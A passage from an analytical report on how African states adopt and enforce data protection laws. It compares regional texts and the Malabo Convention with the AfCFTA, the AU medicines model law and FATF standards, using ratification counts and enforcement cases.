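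Countries also pass data protection laws to gain access to foreign markets. The EU allows free transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Mauritius wanted outsourcing contracts from European companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Mauritius amended its 2004 law twice to move closer to the EU directive, then replaced the law in 2017. Mauritius would very probably have done this without SADC.

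Some national laws were also in progress before the regional text existed. South Africa's parliament began considering its bill in 2009, three years before the SADC model law, although King'ori counts the country among those that looked to the model when drafting. In West Africa, Senegal's statute helped shape the regional act that was later supposed to produce statutes in other countries.

The content of national laws is better evidence of regional influence than their dates. Liberia's president sent the legislature an "Act for the Collection, Processing, Transmission, Storage, Protection, and Use of Personal Information", according to Smart News Liberia's *Boakai Submits Data Privacy Bill to Legislature*. The bill's title follows Article 2 of the ECOWAS act, adopted sixteen years earlier, almost word for word. The Central African Republic's 2024 law has separate data transfer rules for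 the two central African blocs it belongs to, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2025).

Observers disagree about how much regional texts have influenced national laws in southern Africa. The press freedom organisation MISA credits the SADC model with having informed most data laws in the region, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers that regional communities have had "historically minimal influence on national laws". The evidence from data breach clauses is mixed. Cottier and Greenleaf find a duty to report breaches in the laws of seven SADC members but only three ECOWAS members, which is consistent with regional influence because the SADC model contains such a duty and the ECOWAS act does not. However, Lesotho's law came before the model, and most of the others came after the EU included a breach rule in its 2016 regulation. Both observers may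 be right if governments take wording from regional texts but seldom decide to legislate because of them.

### How ECOWAS has used its powers

King'ori concludes that ECOWAS has struggled to enforce the act across its member states, and the survey cites no judgment against a state for failing to pass a data law. In June 2021 a Liberian assistant minister told journalists that the country had no data protection authority and acknowledged that the ECOWAS act required one, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. Liberia's president had signed the act in person eleven years earlier, and it took another five years for the country to have a data protection statute.

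One explanation is that ECOWAS looks like a supranational community but lacks the structure to make its laws enforceable, as *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection* argues. Its record on other binding rules supports this. When heads of state met in July 2026, they praised Côte d'Ivoire as the only member to have removed the air-transport taxes covered by their earlier decision, and complained of persistent arrears in the levy that funds the organisation, according to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026). ECOWAS has acted forcefully on sanctions in the past, but the Institute for Security Studies (2026) finds that it violated one of its own supplementary acts by lifting sanctions on Guinea after the junta there won an election. If members can ignore a decision on airline taxes, which affects every ticket sold in the region, they were never likely to be penalised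 for failing to pass a data law.

A second explanation is that nobody had much reason to complain. A state without a data law mainly harms its own citizens and has little effect on its neighbours. Citizens could in principle have sued, but they would have had to rely on an article that set no deadline.

### The revised act and the departure of three states

ECOWAS left the 2010 act unchanged for sixteen years. In November 2024, officials and data regulators met in Accra to approve a revised draft that had EU and German funding, according to ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act* (2024). allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) reports that the ECOWAS Parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026. The heads of state adopted the text on 19 July.

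The new version moves from the EU's 1995 directive towards its 2016 regulation. Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, lists stronger independence for national authorities, duties to report breaches, standard contracts for transfers within the region and stricter safeguards for data leaving Africa. Lukanda expects national implementation to follow. Under the first act, it took nine years for more than half of the states without a law to pass one. Implementation should be quicker this time because ten of the twelve remaining members can amend an existing law instead of writing a first one. Some members are acting before ECOWAS does. Ghana, for example, published its own replacement bill in October 2025, nine months before the regional text was final.

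The revision came too late to bind Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose withdrawal from ECOWAS took effect in January 2025. All three countries' data statutes remain in force because they are national law, but the governments can now weaken or repeal them without breaching any ECOWAS obligation. As of the AU's July 2024 list, Mali and Burkina Faso had not joined the Malabo Convention either.

Companies in the region may notice the three states' departure before citizens do. Article 36 of the 2010 act allows companies to transfer personal data outside ECOWAS only to countries with adequate protection, and only after informing their national authority. A bank in Dakar would now have to follow this rule when sending customer files to its branch in Bamako. ECOWAS leaders have focused talks with the three states on mobility, trade and counter-terrorism.

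## Data protection statutes and whether they are enforced

By December 2026, 46 of the AU's 55 members had passed a general data protection statute, more than twice as many as had joined the Malabo Convention. About 37 had a regulator in operation. Published records show a penalty or binding order in only eight. About one African state in seven therefore met the three tests for an enforced national law, 25 years after Cape Verde passed the continent's first data protection statute.

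### How many states reach each step

Counts of African data protection laws go out of date quickly. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, counted 38 at the end of March 2024. Raji (2026), in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, counted about 44 in December 2025. Burundi's law followed in January 2026 and Liberia's in August, which makes 46. Counting the states without a law gives the same total, since nine of the African Union's 55 members have none: Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, the Sahrawi Republic, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Sudan. Tech Hive Advisory, in its *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)*, expected six of them to pass or advance a law during the year.

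The most careful recent count of data protection regulators is in *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. In April 2026 it listed 37 operational authorities and 44 laws. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that the payments company Yellow Card counted 39 authorities and 45 laws.

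| Step | States | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AU members | 55 | |
| Statute passed | 46 | 84% |
| Regulator operating | about 37 | 80% |
| Penalty or binding order published | at least 8 | 22% |

Some of the states without a regulator passed their laws too recently to have one, while others have not set one up. Comoros passed its law in 2021 and had still not constituted its authority four years later, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May - June 2025)* (2025). The September-October 2025 issue described the authority in Djibouti, whose law was only months old, as "yet to be established". The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) attributes such gaps to a lack of political will, competing priorities and a shortage of money.

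A state can also lose its regulator. In mid-2026 Niger's government approved a decree dissolving its data protection authority and handing the work to the justice and interior ministries, as Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports. Since 2022 Niger has been a party to the Malabo Convention, which requires an independent authority.

### The eight states with a published penalty

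The largest drop in the number of states comes at the last step, enforcement. The table gives the earliest penalty or binding order that published reviews report for each of the eight states. Raji and colleagues list most of the cases, WeeTracker reports the Ugandan one, and Tech Hive Advisory reports the Tanzanian one.

| State | First statute | Earliest reported penalty or order |
|---|---|---|
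| Kenya | 2019 | 2022: fine of 5 million shillings on the phone maker Oppo |
| Angola | 2011 | 2023: fine of US$150,000 on the mobile operator Africell |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2013 | 2023: order to deactivate the ride-hailing app Yango |
| Eswatini | 2022 | 2023: fine of 150,000 emalangeni on the motor vehicle accident fund |
| Nigeria | 2023 | 2023: fines on banks, telecoms firms and digital lenders |
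| South Africa | 2013 | 2023: fine of 5 million rand on the justice department |
| Tanzania | 2022 | 2025: a fine |
| Uganda | 2019 | 2025: prison term for the director of a digital lender |

Uganda belongs in the table only if the third test is read generously, because that test requires a penalty or order from the regulator, whereas a criminal court imposed the sentence.

Eight is a minimum. English is an official language in six of these states, and the reviews that collect penalties are mostly in English, so they probably miss some decisions by French- and Arabic-speaking regulators. Even if the true number were twice as high, more than half of the states with an operating regulator would still have no published penalty.

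The time between a country's first data protection statute and its earliest reported penalty ranges from under a year in Nigeria, which had already enforced a weaker regulation, to twelve years in Angola, with a median of four and a half years. The median understates how long a new law is likely to take to produce a penalty, because it excludes every state that has yet to penalise anyone.

Much of the other regulators' work is paperwork that the statutes require. In one quarter of 2026, Senegal's authority processed 286 declarations from organisations handling personal data and 31 requests for authorisation, and granted 27 authorisations. Tanzania's regulator spent the spring of 2026 getting organisations to register before a deadline. Registration lets a regulator know which organisations it must supervise, and in some countries it brings in fees, whereas an investigation needs lawyers and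 technicians, and the offender may appeal.

Money is a constraint even for the oldest authorities. Senegal has had a data protection law since 2008. In September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the chairman of its parliament's law committee told a meeting of French-speaking regulators that their main challenge was getting adequate resources.

### Treaty parties and statutes

If the Malabo Convention were driving national legislation, its parties should be well ahead of other states. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) adds Madagascar and Lesotho to the 18 known parties, bringing the number of named parties to 20, which matches the best estimate of the total.

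| | Has a statute | No statute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo party | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not a party | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Total | 46 | 9 | 55 |

Ninety per cent of treaty parties have a data protection statute, compared with 80% of other states. This difference is too small to draw a conclusion from. If the nine states without a statute were distributed at random among all 55, there would be a more than 25% chance that two or fewer were treaty parties. Madagascar and Lesotho may not have deposited their ratifications yet, but counting them as non-parties barely changes the percentages.

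The order of events is stronger evidence against the convention's influence. Sixteen of the 18 parties with a statute had passed it before the year they joined. Rwanda joined in 2019 and passed its law in 2021, and Zambia did both in 2021. So the convention could have prompted a first statute in at most two countries.

Namibia and Mozambique are the two parties without the general data protection law that the treaty requires. Namibia has been a party since February 2019 and Mozambique since January 2020, and both still have only drafts. Mozambique does, however, have a public body that runs an online service for reporting data breaches, and the country published cloud computing regulations in early 2026.

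By contrast, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa passed statutes without ratifying the treaty, and all three have imposed fines. Of the eight states with a published penalty, two (Angola and Côte d'Ivoire) are among the treaty's 20 parties and six are among the 35 non-parties. This is weak evidence about whether ratification affects enforcement, but it shows that a state can enforce a data law without ratifying.

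### Where the pressure to legislate came from

European law is the most visible outside influence. Raji and colleagues say African states legislated partly because the EU limits data transfers to countries without adequate protection. Cape Verde modelled its law on that of Portugal, its former colonial ruler, and France helped French-speaking governments draft theirs. Juma and Faturoti (2025) argue in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* that the former French colonies that legislated early did so largely in response to directives from France.

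Kenya shows the effect of a change in European law most clearly. Its government drafted a data protection bill in 2009 that covered too little of the private sector and fell short of the East African framework. The 2010 constitution created an explicit right to privacy, but later bills failed until 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive. Kenya passed its act in 2019, using the GDPR's terms and its definition of consent. By then, the constitution and the regional framework had both been in place for about nine years without leading to a statute.

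Copying European data protection law has been slow to bring trade benefits. More than twenty years after Mauritius passed its first data protection law, its national technology plan still lists an EU adequacy decision as a goal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Kenya's talks with the EU entered their final stages only in mid-2026. Companies can use contractual safeguards instead, so lacking an adequacy decision makes business with Europe more expensive but doesn't prevent it. This probably explains why the prospect of European trade strongly influenced Mauritius, which had an outsourcing industry to build, and had much less effect on countries without one.

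The EU also has a more formal means of influence in the Samoa Agreement, which it signed with a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states in November 2023. The agreement requires its parties to have adequate data protection legislation and independent supervisory authorities. It came too late to explain most African statutes, but it could matter for the remaining nine, and for states whose authorities exist in law but not in practice.

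The Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU, opened its own data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. Six African states have joined it: Burkina Faso, Cape Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia. All six had a data protection statute by 2010, so this treaty too mostly attracted governments that had already legislated. Article 4 makes that almost inevitable, because it requires a state to have its domestic measures in place by the time the treaty takes effect for it. A country like Namibia or Mozambique could not properly join Convention 108 and then spend seven years drafting a law.

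Domestic scandals have influenced the enforcement of data protection laws more than their passage. The best-known scandals came after the laws were in place. Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, led to a Kenyan parliamentary inquiry in 2023, four years after the country's act, and the inquiry's findings have contributed to proposals to amend it. Nigerians' identity records were found for sale online at 100 naira each in June 2024, a year after Nigeria's act. Regulators in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana have also been busy with digital lenders that harass borrowers and their contacts. On this record, a scandal is unlikely to lead a government to pass its first data law, but it may well influence which targets a regulator chooses first.

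### What the laws provide for on paper

European influence has made African data laws very similar. In a study by Raji and colleagues, three researchers independently coded the enforcement provisions of 20 African statutes available in English.

- All 20 laws set up a dedicated authority and cover both public bodies and private companies.
- All 20 contain financial and criminal sanctions.
- Seventeen (85%) provide for administrative sanctions, such as fines or orders from the authority itself.
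- Thirteen (65%) allow people to sue over violations.
- Eleven (55%) reach organisations outside the country.

The study also found that all 20 laws require organisations to register with the authority or notify it before processing data. This is doubtful for Seychelles, because its 2023 act dropped registration.

These figures describe legal texts, which are a poor guide to what happens in practice. All 20 laws include financial sanctions, but only seven of the 20 countries have a published penalty. The eighth country with one, Angola, was not in the sample. Botswana and Seychelles are in the sample and are coded as having authorities and sanctions, but their histories show that this can mean little.

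### Seychelles and Botswana: replacing a first law that did not work

Seychelles passed a data protection act in 2002, never implemented it, and replaced it in 2023. The act relied on registering "data users" and "computer bureaux", terms that were already dated, and placed few other duties on them. For those 21 years, a count of African data laws could include Seychelles even though its act had no practical effect.

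The new act drops registration and instead requires organisations to keep records, secure the data they hold and report breaches. The country's Information Commission can audit organisations on its own initiative, issue enforcement notices and impose fines, whereas the older act gave only limited powers that depended on warrants. The Future of Privacy Forum sees this as a move from a largely symbolic law to an enforceable one. That fairly describes the act's text, but the Commission does not yet appear among the regulators with published penalties.

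Mauritius, another island state in the Indian Ocean, passed its first data protection law two years after Seychelles but kept it up to date to support its outsourcing trade. Two countries are limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that a law lasts better when a domestic industry depends on it.

Botswana's parliament passed its first data protection act in 2018, but a transition period that began in 2021 was still running when parliament replaced the act in 2024. The first act left basic matters unclear, including how independent the regulator was and how far its enforcement powers went. It treated companies that process data on behalf of others as agents, which made it hard to tell who was responsible when something went wrong. Its sanctions were fixed fines and criminal penalties, which are hard to scale to the size of the offence.

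Botswana's 2024 act defines the regulator's authority, gives processors their own duties and introduces proportionate administrative fines. It took effect in January 2025, according to MyJoyOnline. Botswana therefore took more than six years after its first statute to get a law with workable powers, and it too has yet to join the eight.

Botswana's first act had these gaps even though the SADC model law had offered a chapter on enforcement six years earlier.

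### Kenya: many decisions, small fines

Kenya has the fullest enforcement record in Africa. Its regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, started with too little money and staff. Juma and Faturoti report that some organisations broke the law, assuming nobody would act. The government added regulations on complaints and enforcement in 2021. In December 2022 the office fined Oppo 5 million Kenyan shillings, about US$40,000, for not complying with its earlier orders.

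Digital lenders then took up much of the office's time. It received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, of which 54% concerned digital lending. It audited 40 lenders. In one case it combined six complaints, all made within 40 days, against Mulla Pride, which had bombarded people with calls and messages demanding repayment of loans that others had taken out. The office fined the company 2.975 million shillings. By 2025 it was issuing more than 110 decisions a year.

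The fines are small. *Africa Privacy Report 2023/2024* (2024), by Bonyo, Clarke, Onyango and colleagues at the Nairobi organisation Lawyers Hub, puts Kenya's fines for 2023 at about US$124,700 in total. Angola's single fine on Africell was larger.

Kenya's data protection statute caps fines at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings therefore faces at most 1 million, while a telecoms company with a turnover of 100 billion faces at most 5 million, or 0.005% of its turnover. Juma and Faturoti warn that a large company can treat such a fine as a running cost, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes repeat offenders among Kenya's digital lenders. A percentage limit alone would also have protected small businesses.

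Kenyan courts can award damages above the cap on the regulator's fines. In 2026 the High Court ordered the telecoms company Safaricom to pay 9.9 million shillings, nearly twice the cap, to 11 subscribers whose constitutional right to privacy it had violated.

It is harder to tell whether offenders pay their fines. Juma and Faturoti describe fines as a significant contribution to the regulator's finances, which implies that a fair number of offenders pay, but they do not say how much was collected. Companies appeal to the High Court so often that a Kenyan professional society has proposed a separate tribunal to reduce the judges' caseload. The evidence of compliance with orders is firmer. After a court ruled that Worldcoin's collection of biometric data was unlawful, the regulator confirmed in early 2026 that the project had deleted the data.

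### Nigeria: larger fines, weaker independence

Nigeria began enforcing data protection rules before it had a statute. Its technology agency issued a data protection regulation in 2019 and used it to sanction an online lender, Soko Loan, in 2021. Powerful companies disputed whether a regulation that parliament had never passed could bind them. The 2023 act resolved the dispute and created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. That year the regulator fined banks and other institutions more than 350 million naira but did not name them.

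In Nigeria, an organisation that the commission classes as of major importance faces a fine of up to 10 million naira or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. Smaller organisations face up to 2 million naira. For the Kenyan telecoms company above, a 2% limit would allow a fine 400 times larger than Kenya's law does.

Juma and Faturoti nonetheless concluded in May 2025 that Kenya had made measurable progress while Nigeria was still struggling with the foundations. They had two good reasons. One is that Nigeria's commission depends on other regulators for money and could hesitate to punish a company that one of them supervises, whereas Kenya's parliament funds its office directly. The other is that the Nigerian commissioner answers to a council. Ministers in both countries can also issue directions to the regulator.

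But much of the article's evidence came from 2023, and Nigeria has moved quickly since. Tech Hive Advisory's *Nigeria* describes record enforcement in 2025. The commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about US$500,000 for intrusive handling of personal data. In early 2026 it gave universities and colleges 21 days to prove that they were complying. The commission's weak independence has not stopped it from acting against large companies, though acting against a government ministry will be a harder test. South Africa's regulator did so in 2023, when it fined the justice department, which had let licences for its antivirus and intrusion detection software lapse.

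Nigeria's best-known privacy penalty, and the largest in Africa against a big technology company, came from its consumer protection watchdog rather than its data protection authority. In July 2024 the watchdog fined Meta US$220 million for violating consumer and data laws, while other African data penalties have averaged less than US$1 million, according to Raji and colleagues.

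## The continental free trade agreement and the medicines model law

The regional data texts gave governments little beyond a statute to copy. Two AU texts from other fields also offered market access or technical help. The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) agreement of 2018 is a treaty that cuts import taxes between the states that join it. The AU Model Law on Medical Products Regulation of 2016 is voluntary, like the data protection model laws, but the AU and its donors supported it with training and legal drafters. If market access or technical help makes regional texts become enforced national law, the effect should be visible in these two cases.

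### Twenty-two ratifications in thirteen months

Forty-four states signed the trade agreement in Kigali on 21 March 2018, the day the AU adopted it. It needed 22 deposited ratifications to enter into force, compared with 15 for Malabo. The twenty-second arrived on 30 April 2019, according to the African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Agreement* (2023), and the agreement entered into force a month later. It had reached 15 deposits in under eleven months, while Malabo took almost nine years. The Conversation's *More work lies ahead to make Africa's new free trade area succeed* called this "a record pace", although the AU's founding treaty had been quicker.

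The adoption rate up to the twenty-second deposit is:

- The 33 states that had not deposited by 30 April 2019 had each been free to do so for 1.11 years, or 36.6 state-years together.
- The 22 that had deposited waited between 50 days (Ghana and Kenya) and 405 days, or 16.2 state-years together.
- The total is 52.8 state-years, and 22 ÷ 52.8 ≈ 0.42, or 42% a year.

Before the agreement took effect, states joined at more than twelve times Malabo's average rate of 3.3%. A rate this high is no longer close to a yearly probability, so a state outside the agreement at the start of a year had about a 34% chance of joining by the end of it. Governments kept joining after the agreement took effect. By September 2023, 47 states had deposited ratifications across 135 state-years, a rate of 35%.

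Fifty states had ratified the agreement by March 2026, according to South African trade officials' figures in AmCham South Africa's *Update on the AfCFTA* (2026). Benin, Libya, South Sudan and Sudan had signed but not ratified, and Eritrea had not signed.

### What joining offered and what staying out cost

The agreement commits its parties to remove import taxes on 90% of product categories over five to ten years and on another 7% over ten to thirteen. Only states that have ratified and published their tariff schedules get these lower rates. A shirt maker in a country that stays out pays the full tax at a neighbour's border, while a competitor from a member country pays less each year. Governments also had a reason to join early, because latecomers risked having to accept terms that others had settled. According to a commentary on the London School of Economics blogs, the treaty took effect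 while its tariff schedules, rules of origin and dispute procedures were still under negotiation, and states that had not deposited their ratifications by then were not parties to it.

The agreement was also easier to ratify because its text was unfinished. In 2018, a finance minister could support it without knowing which tariffs the country would have to cut, or by how much. Each government had to commit to specific cuts only later, when it had to publish a schedule.

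Deposits came in bursts around fixed dates. Seven arrived between 1 and 11 February 2019, as heads of state gathered for a summit in Addis Ababa. Only one arrived in the year after early October 2019, and the pandemic probably explains part of that lull. Five more came in November and early December 2020, just before trading formally began on 1 January 2021. Cameroon had ratified in January 2020 but did not deposit until that December. Nigeria, which signed only in July 2019, deposited four days after Cameroon.

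General enthusiasm for continental integration cannot account for how quickly governments ratified the trade agreement. The AU adopted a protocol on the free movement of people in the same year, 2018, and only Mali, Niger, Rwanda and São Tomé and Príncipe have ratified it, according to Semafor's *Intra-Africa commerce could reach 53% if AfCFTA were fully implemented*. That is about 1% of members a year, from the same governments in the same period. The protocol requires governments to loosen control of their borders, a large concession of sovereignty, and it offers treasuries no comparable gain. The prestige of ratifying early could still explain the trade agreement's speed, because presidents had made the free trade area the AU's flagship project. Ghana, one of the first two states to deposit its ratification, now hosts the agreement's secretariat.

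### Far less trade than ratification

Ratifying the agreement did not start trade under it. A government also had to get its tariff schedule approved and gazette it (publish it in the official journal) so that customs officers could apply it. The South African figures for March 2026 show at which step states stopped.

| Step | States |
|---|---|
| AU members | 55 |
| Signed | 54 |
| Ratified | 50 |
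| Tariff offer approved by the Secretariat | 48 |
| Tariff schedule gazetted | 25 |
| Commitments on trade in services gazetted | 5 |

The World Bank calls implementation "slow and uneven" and counted 24 published tariff schedules in May 2026. About half of the parties had not started preferential trade more than five years after its official launch. The five states with gazetted commitments on services all belong to the East African Community.

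The largest economies took years to put the agreement into effect after ratifying it. South Africa deposited its ratification in February 2019 and gazetted its tariff schedule in January 2024. Nigeria adopted its tariff schedule in April 2025, more than four years after depositing its ratification, and agreed to lift some of its import bans only a year after that. Both governments had to overcome domestic resistance that they had put off confronting when they ratified.

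Trade under the agreement is growing quickly from almost nothing. South Africa exported goods worth R485 million under it in 2024 and R1.386 billion, nearly three times as much, between January and July 2025, according to SAnews' *Minister Tau briefs Parly on SA's trade relations*. Its exports to all of Africa came to R531.6 billion in the first eleven months of 2024, according to the tax authority SARS (2024), so the agreement covered less than 0.1% of them. The comparison is a little unfair because trade with South Africa's neighbours continues under older SADC and customs union rules. Across the continent, participating states had issued 8,561 certificates of origin, which exporters need to claim the lower tax, by mid-2025, according to the news site The Habari Network. That is about five a day since trading began.

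Total trade between African countries is a poor measure of the agreement's effect because it includes goods moving under older regional deals or at full tariff. Nairametrics' *Afreximbank* (2026) reports that this trade rose 5.5% in 2025 to $213.8 billion. Trade within the continent made up 18% of Africa's commerce in 2026, compared with 13% of imports and 17% of exports in 2019, so there is no sign yet of a large shift.

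In its implementation, the trade agreement resembles the data protection laws more than its ratification record suggests. The prospect of market access brought governments into the treaty within months, but it had a much weaker effect on their decisions to cut tariffs, which reduced revenue and exposed domestic producers to competition.

### The Digital Trade Protocol

The agreement's newer protocols show whether technology rules move as quickly as the original treaty did. The AU adopted the Digital Trade Protocol in February 2024 and eight annexes a year later. The annexes cover subjects from cross-border payments to data transfers, and one covers emerging and advanced technologies, a category broad enough to include AI. Part VII of the protocol also covers these technologies, alongside financial and communications technology, according to IISD's *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol*. Another annex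 sets out when a government has a legitimate public-interest reason to demand a company's source code, which could matter to a future AI regulator that wants to inspect how a system works.

The African Union's *Protocol to the AfCFTA Agreement on Digital Trade* could become the AU's most relevant binding text on AI. It has a dispute settlement clause, whereas the Malabo Convention leaves disputes to negotiation and mediation. But the protocol needs 22 ratifications of its own to enter into force, and it defines a party as a state that has ratified the protocol itself, so membership of the free trade area is not enough.

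Nigeria's cabinet announced ratification on 6 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria approved ratification of protocol*. The World Bank also treats Nigeria as having ratified, but neither source reports that Nigeria has deposited its instrument of ratification with the AU. Because Nigeria is a dualist state, its legislature will also need to pass an act to make the protocol national law.

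No official tally of the other ratifications has appeared. In March 2026 the South African officials said the protocol was not yet in force. At a forum in Lagos that closed on 2 July, delegates made faster ratification the first of eight calls to action, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). Trade ministers meeting in Abuja also asked for faster ratification, according to the University of Cape Town's *Policy, Progress and the People behind the AfCFTA* (2026). By then, 29 months had passed since the protocol's adoption, more than twice as long as the original agreement took to collect its 22 deposits.

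Unfinished annexes may have held some governments back from ratifying the digital protocol, though missing schedules had not deterred them in 2018. The protocols on investment, competition and intellectual property have also moved much more slowly than the tariff deal, though the states, secretariat and ratification threshold are the same. They date from February 2023, and three years later all three were still short of the 22 ratifications required. This suggests that governments hurried specifically for the tariff deal, and that attaching an AI clause to a popular treaty does little to speed the clause's adoption.

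### The medicines model law and its missed target

The medicines model law takes the opposite approach. It is not binding, but countries get help adopting it. AU heads of state endorsed it in January 2016. Its 35 articles provide for an autonomous regulator that approves medicines, licenses manufacturers, inspects premises, recalls dangerous products and charges fees. They also provide for regulators to cooperate, so that one country can rely on another's assessment instead of repeating it.

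Forty of 46 sub-Saharan countries already had a medicines law, but only 15% of regulators had the legal power to carry out all the critical functions, according to *The domestication of the African Union model law on medical products regulation* (Ncube, Dube and Ward, 2023). Adopting the model law therefore usually meant amending an existing act.

AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, set a target of 25 states domesticating the medicines model law by 2020 (*Capacity strengthening of legal and regulatory experts*, 2019). *A Guidance Document for Domestication of the African Union Model Law* (AUDA-NEPAD, 2021) counts a state as having domesticated the law if it copies the text, adopts all the essential provisions, or already has a law that matches, so a state could count towards the target without changing its law.

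The guidance also includes a survey from 2018 and 2019. Of the 26 states that answered, four said they had finished (Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and South Africa), thirteen said the work was under way and nine had not started. *Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* (Ncube, Dube and Ward, 2021) counts 17 states that had adopted or adapted the law. This equals the four finished and thirteen unfinished cases combined, so it is probably an overcount. The paper lists Seychelles as an adopter, but the country had no medicines legislation when the same researchers surveyed regulators in late 2021.

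That later survey reached 45 regulators, and 21 answered. Seven said they had domesticated the law: those of Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, The Gambia and Tunisia, and two in Tanzania, where Zanzibar has its own. Adding these six countries to the four from the earlier survey gives ten, well short of the target of 25. Ten is a minimum, because regulators that did not reply may also have domesticated the law. If a third of all 55 states had done so, matching the share among the regulators that answered, the total would be about 18, still below the target.

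The exact dates are uncertain, but they hardly affect the adoption rate. Ten states finished in the 5.8 years to late 2021, which gives a rate of 3.1% a year if they all finished at the end of that period and 3.8% if they all finished at the start. This is close to Malabo's rate and far below the 9% to 14% for data protection statutes in the blocs with voluntary model laws. Those higher rates somewhat overstate adoption of the model laws, because they count any general data statute, however little it drew on the model.

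### Who got help, and who finished

Support for the model law included an article-by-article drafting guide, a 2018 seminar for legal experts from thirteen states, and a 2019 regional workshop for southern and west African governments. A World Bank project helped Comoros, Madagascar, Namibia and Seychelles review their laws in mid-2020, and a UNDP partnership supported Ghana and Senegal.

In the 2018–19 survey, ten of the 17 states that had started or finished reported receiving technical help, compared with one of the nine that had not started. The help may not have caused the progress, because governments usually call in drafting experts after deciding to change a law. The six states that received the direct support in 2020 and 2021 are a better test. Four of them answered the late-2021 survey, and none of the four had finished. But donors had chosen some of the slowest states, and an amendment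 can easily take longer than eighteen months. According to PATH's *Driving regulatory reform to protect Africa from unsafe medical products* (2026), Seychelles was still sending people to a training workshop on the model law in early 2026.

Whether a state had already begun domesticating the law was a better predictor. Of the thirteen states with work under way in 2018–19, eight replied again in 2021, and four of those had finished. None of the five states that replied again but had not begun by 2018–19 had finished. Yet 13 of the 14 regulators without a domesticated law in 2021 said they planned to have one.

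The regulators' answers suggest that bills advanced because someone inside government championed them. Sixteen of the 21 regulators had someone on their own staff who pushed the law, usually in the legal department. In one case, the head of the agency drafted the bill and took it through the board, the ministry, the attorney general's office, the cabinet and the legislature. These officials had something to gain, because the model law gives a regulator more autonomy and lets it collect its own fees. Kenya's regulator reported higher revenue after adopting it. Regulators blamed delays on shortages of money and staff, competing priorities, and overlap with other institutions. Only one respondent raised sovereignty, arguing that each country should decide for itself what to regulate. The survey may well overstate the regulators' importance, since it did not include finance ministers or members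 of parliament.

### Whether the regulators improved

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates medicines regulators on a scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) found that, in its region of 47 states, two regulators had reached level 3 in 2018 and seven had by July 2025. The same office later reported a rise from one to eight in *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. On the 2025 list, 37 regulators were still at level 1, meaning they had only some elements of a system.

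There were also gains lower on the scale. A network of regulators and ethics committees cut the time it takes to assess fast-tracked clinical trials from at least six months to 30 days. The share of states with a medical device regulator rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025. But only 25 countries regularly check the quality of medicines already on sale.

The model law probably did little to bring regulators to level 3. Three of the seven regulators at that level (Rwanda, South Africa and Tanzania) are in countries that reported domesticating the law. Excluding Tunisia, which WHO places in another region, three of the nine countries known to have domesticated it had reached level 3, compared with four of the other 38. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Ghana reached level 3 under a 2012 public health act that predates the model law, and told both surveys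 that it had not completed domestication. Six countries that changed their laws remained at level 1 or had no rating.

WHO's rating may have had more effect. It gives a regulator a published grade and a list of specific gaps, and at least one country amended its medicines law to close gaps that a WHO assessment had found. Plans to manufacture vaccines and medicines locally are another likely influence. Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, all at level 3, are among the seven countries whose local production WHO has supported. Training also reached 673 regulatory staff in 39 countries between 2018 and 2024. All of this coincided with the AU's programme, often with the same donors, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

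The treaty creating the African Medicines Agency, which the AU adopted in February 2019, is a binding text to compare with the model law. WHO backed a special envoy who lobbied heads of state to join. ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026) reports that 31 states had ratified by February 2026. Even if all 31 had ratified on the last possible day, the rate would be 8% of member states a year, more than twice the model law's. Ratifying the treaty was also easier than adopting the model law, since it did not require a government to rewrite its own medicines act. GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* reports that the AU's harmonisation programme passed to the new agency in 2026. Funding remains a problem, and WHO found that regional assessments of medicines were irregular because they depended on donors.

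## Anti-money-laundering standards that carry a penalty

Like the medicines model law, the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are legally voluntary, but a state that ignores them can find it harder and more expensive to receive money from abroad. The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations set out how governments should stop criminals and terrorists from moving money through banks, companies and charities. Although the Recommendations are not a treaty and no state has ratified them, more than 200 states and territories have committed to them, and nearly every African state has a law against money laundering.

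### From a recommendation to the grey list

A Recommendation reads much like an article of a model law. It may require a state, for example, to make banks identify their customers, or to set up an office that receives reports of suspicious transactions.

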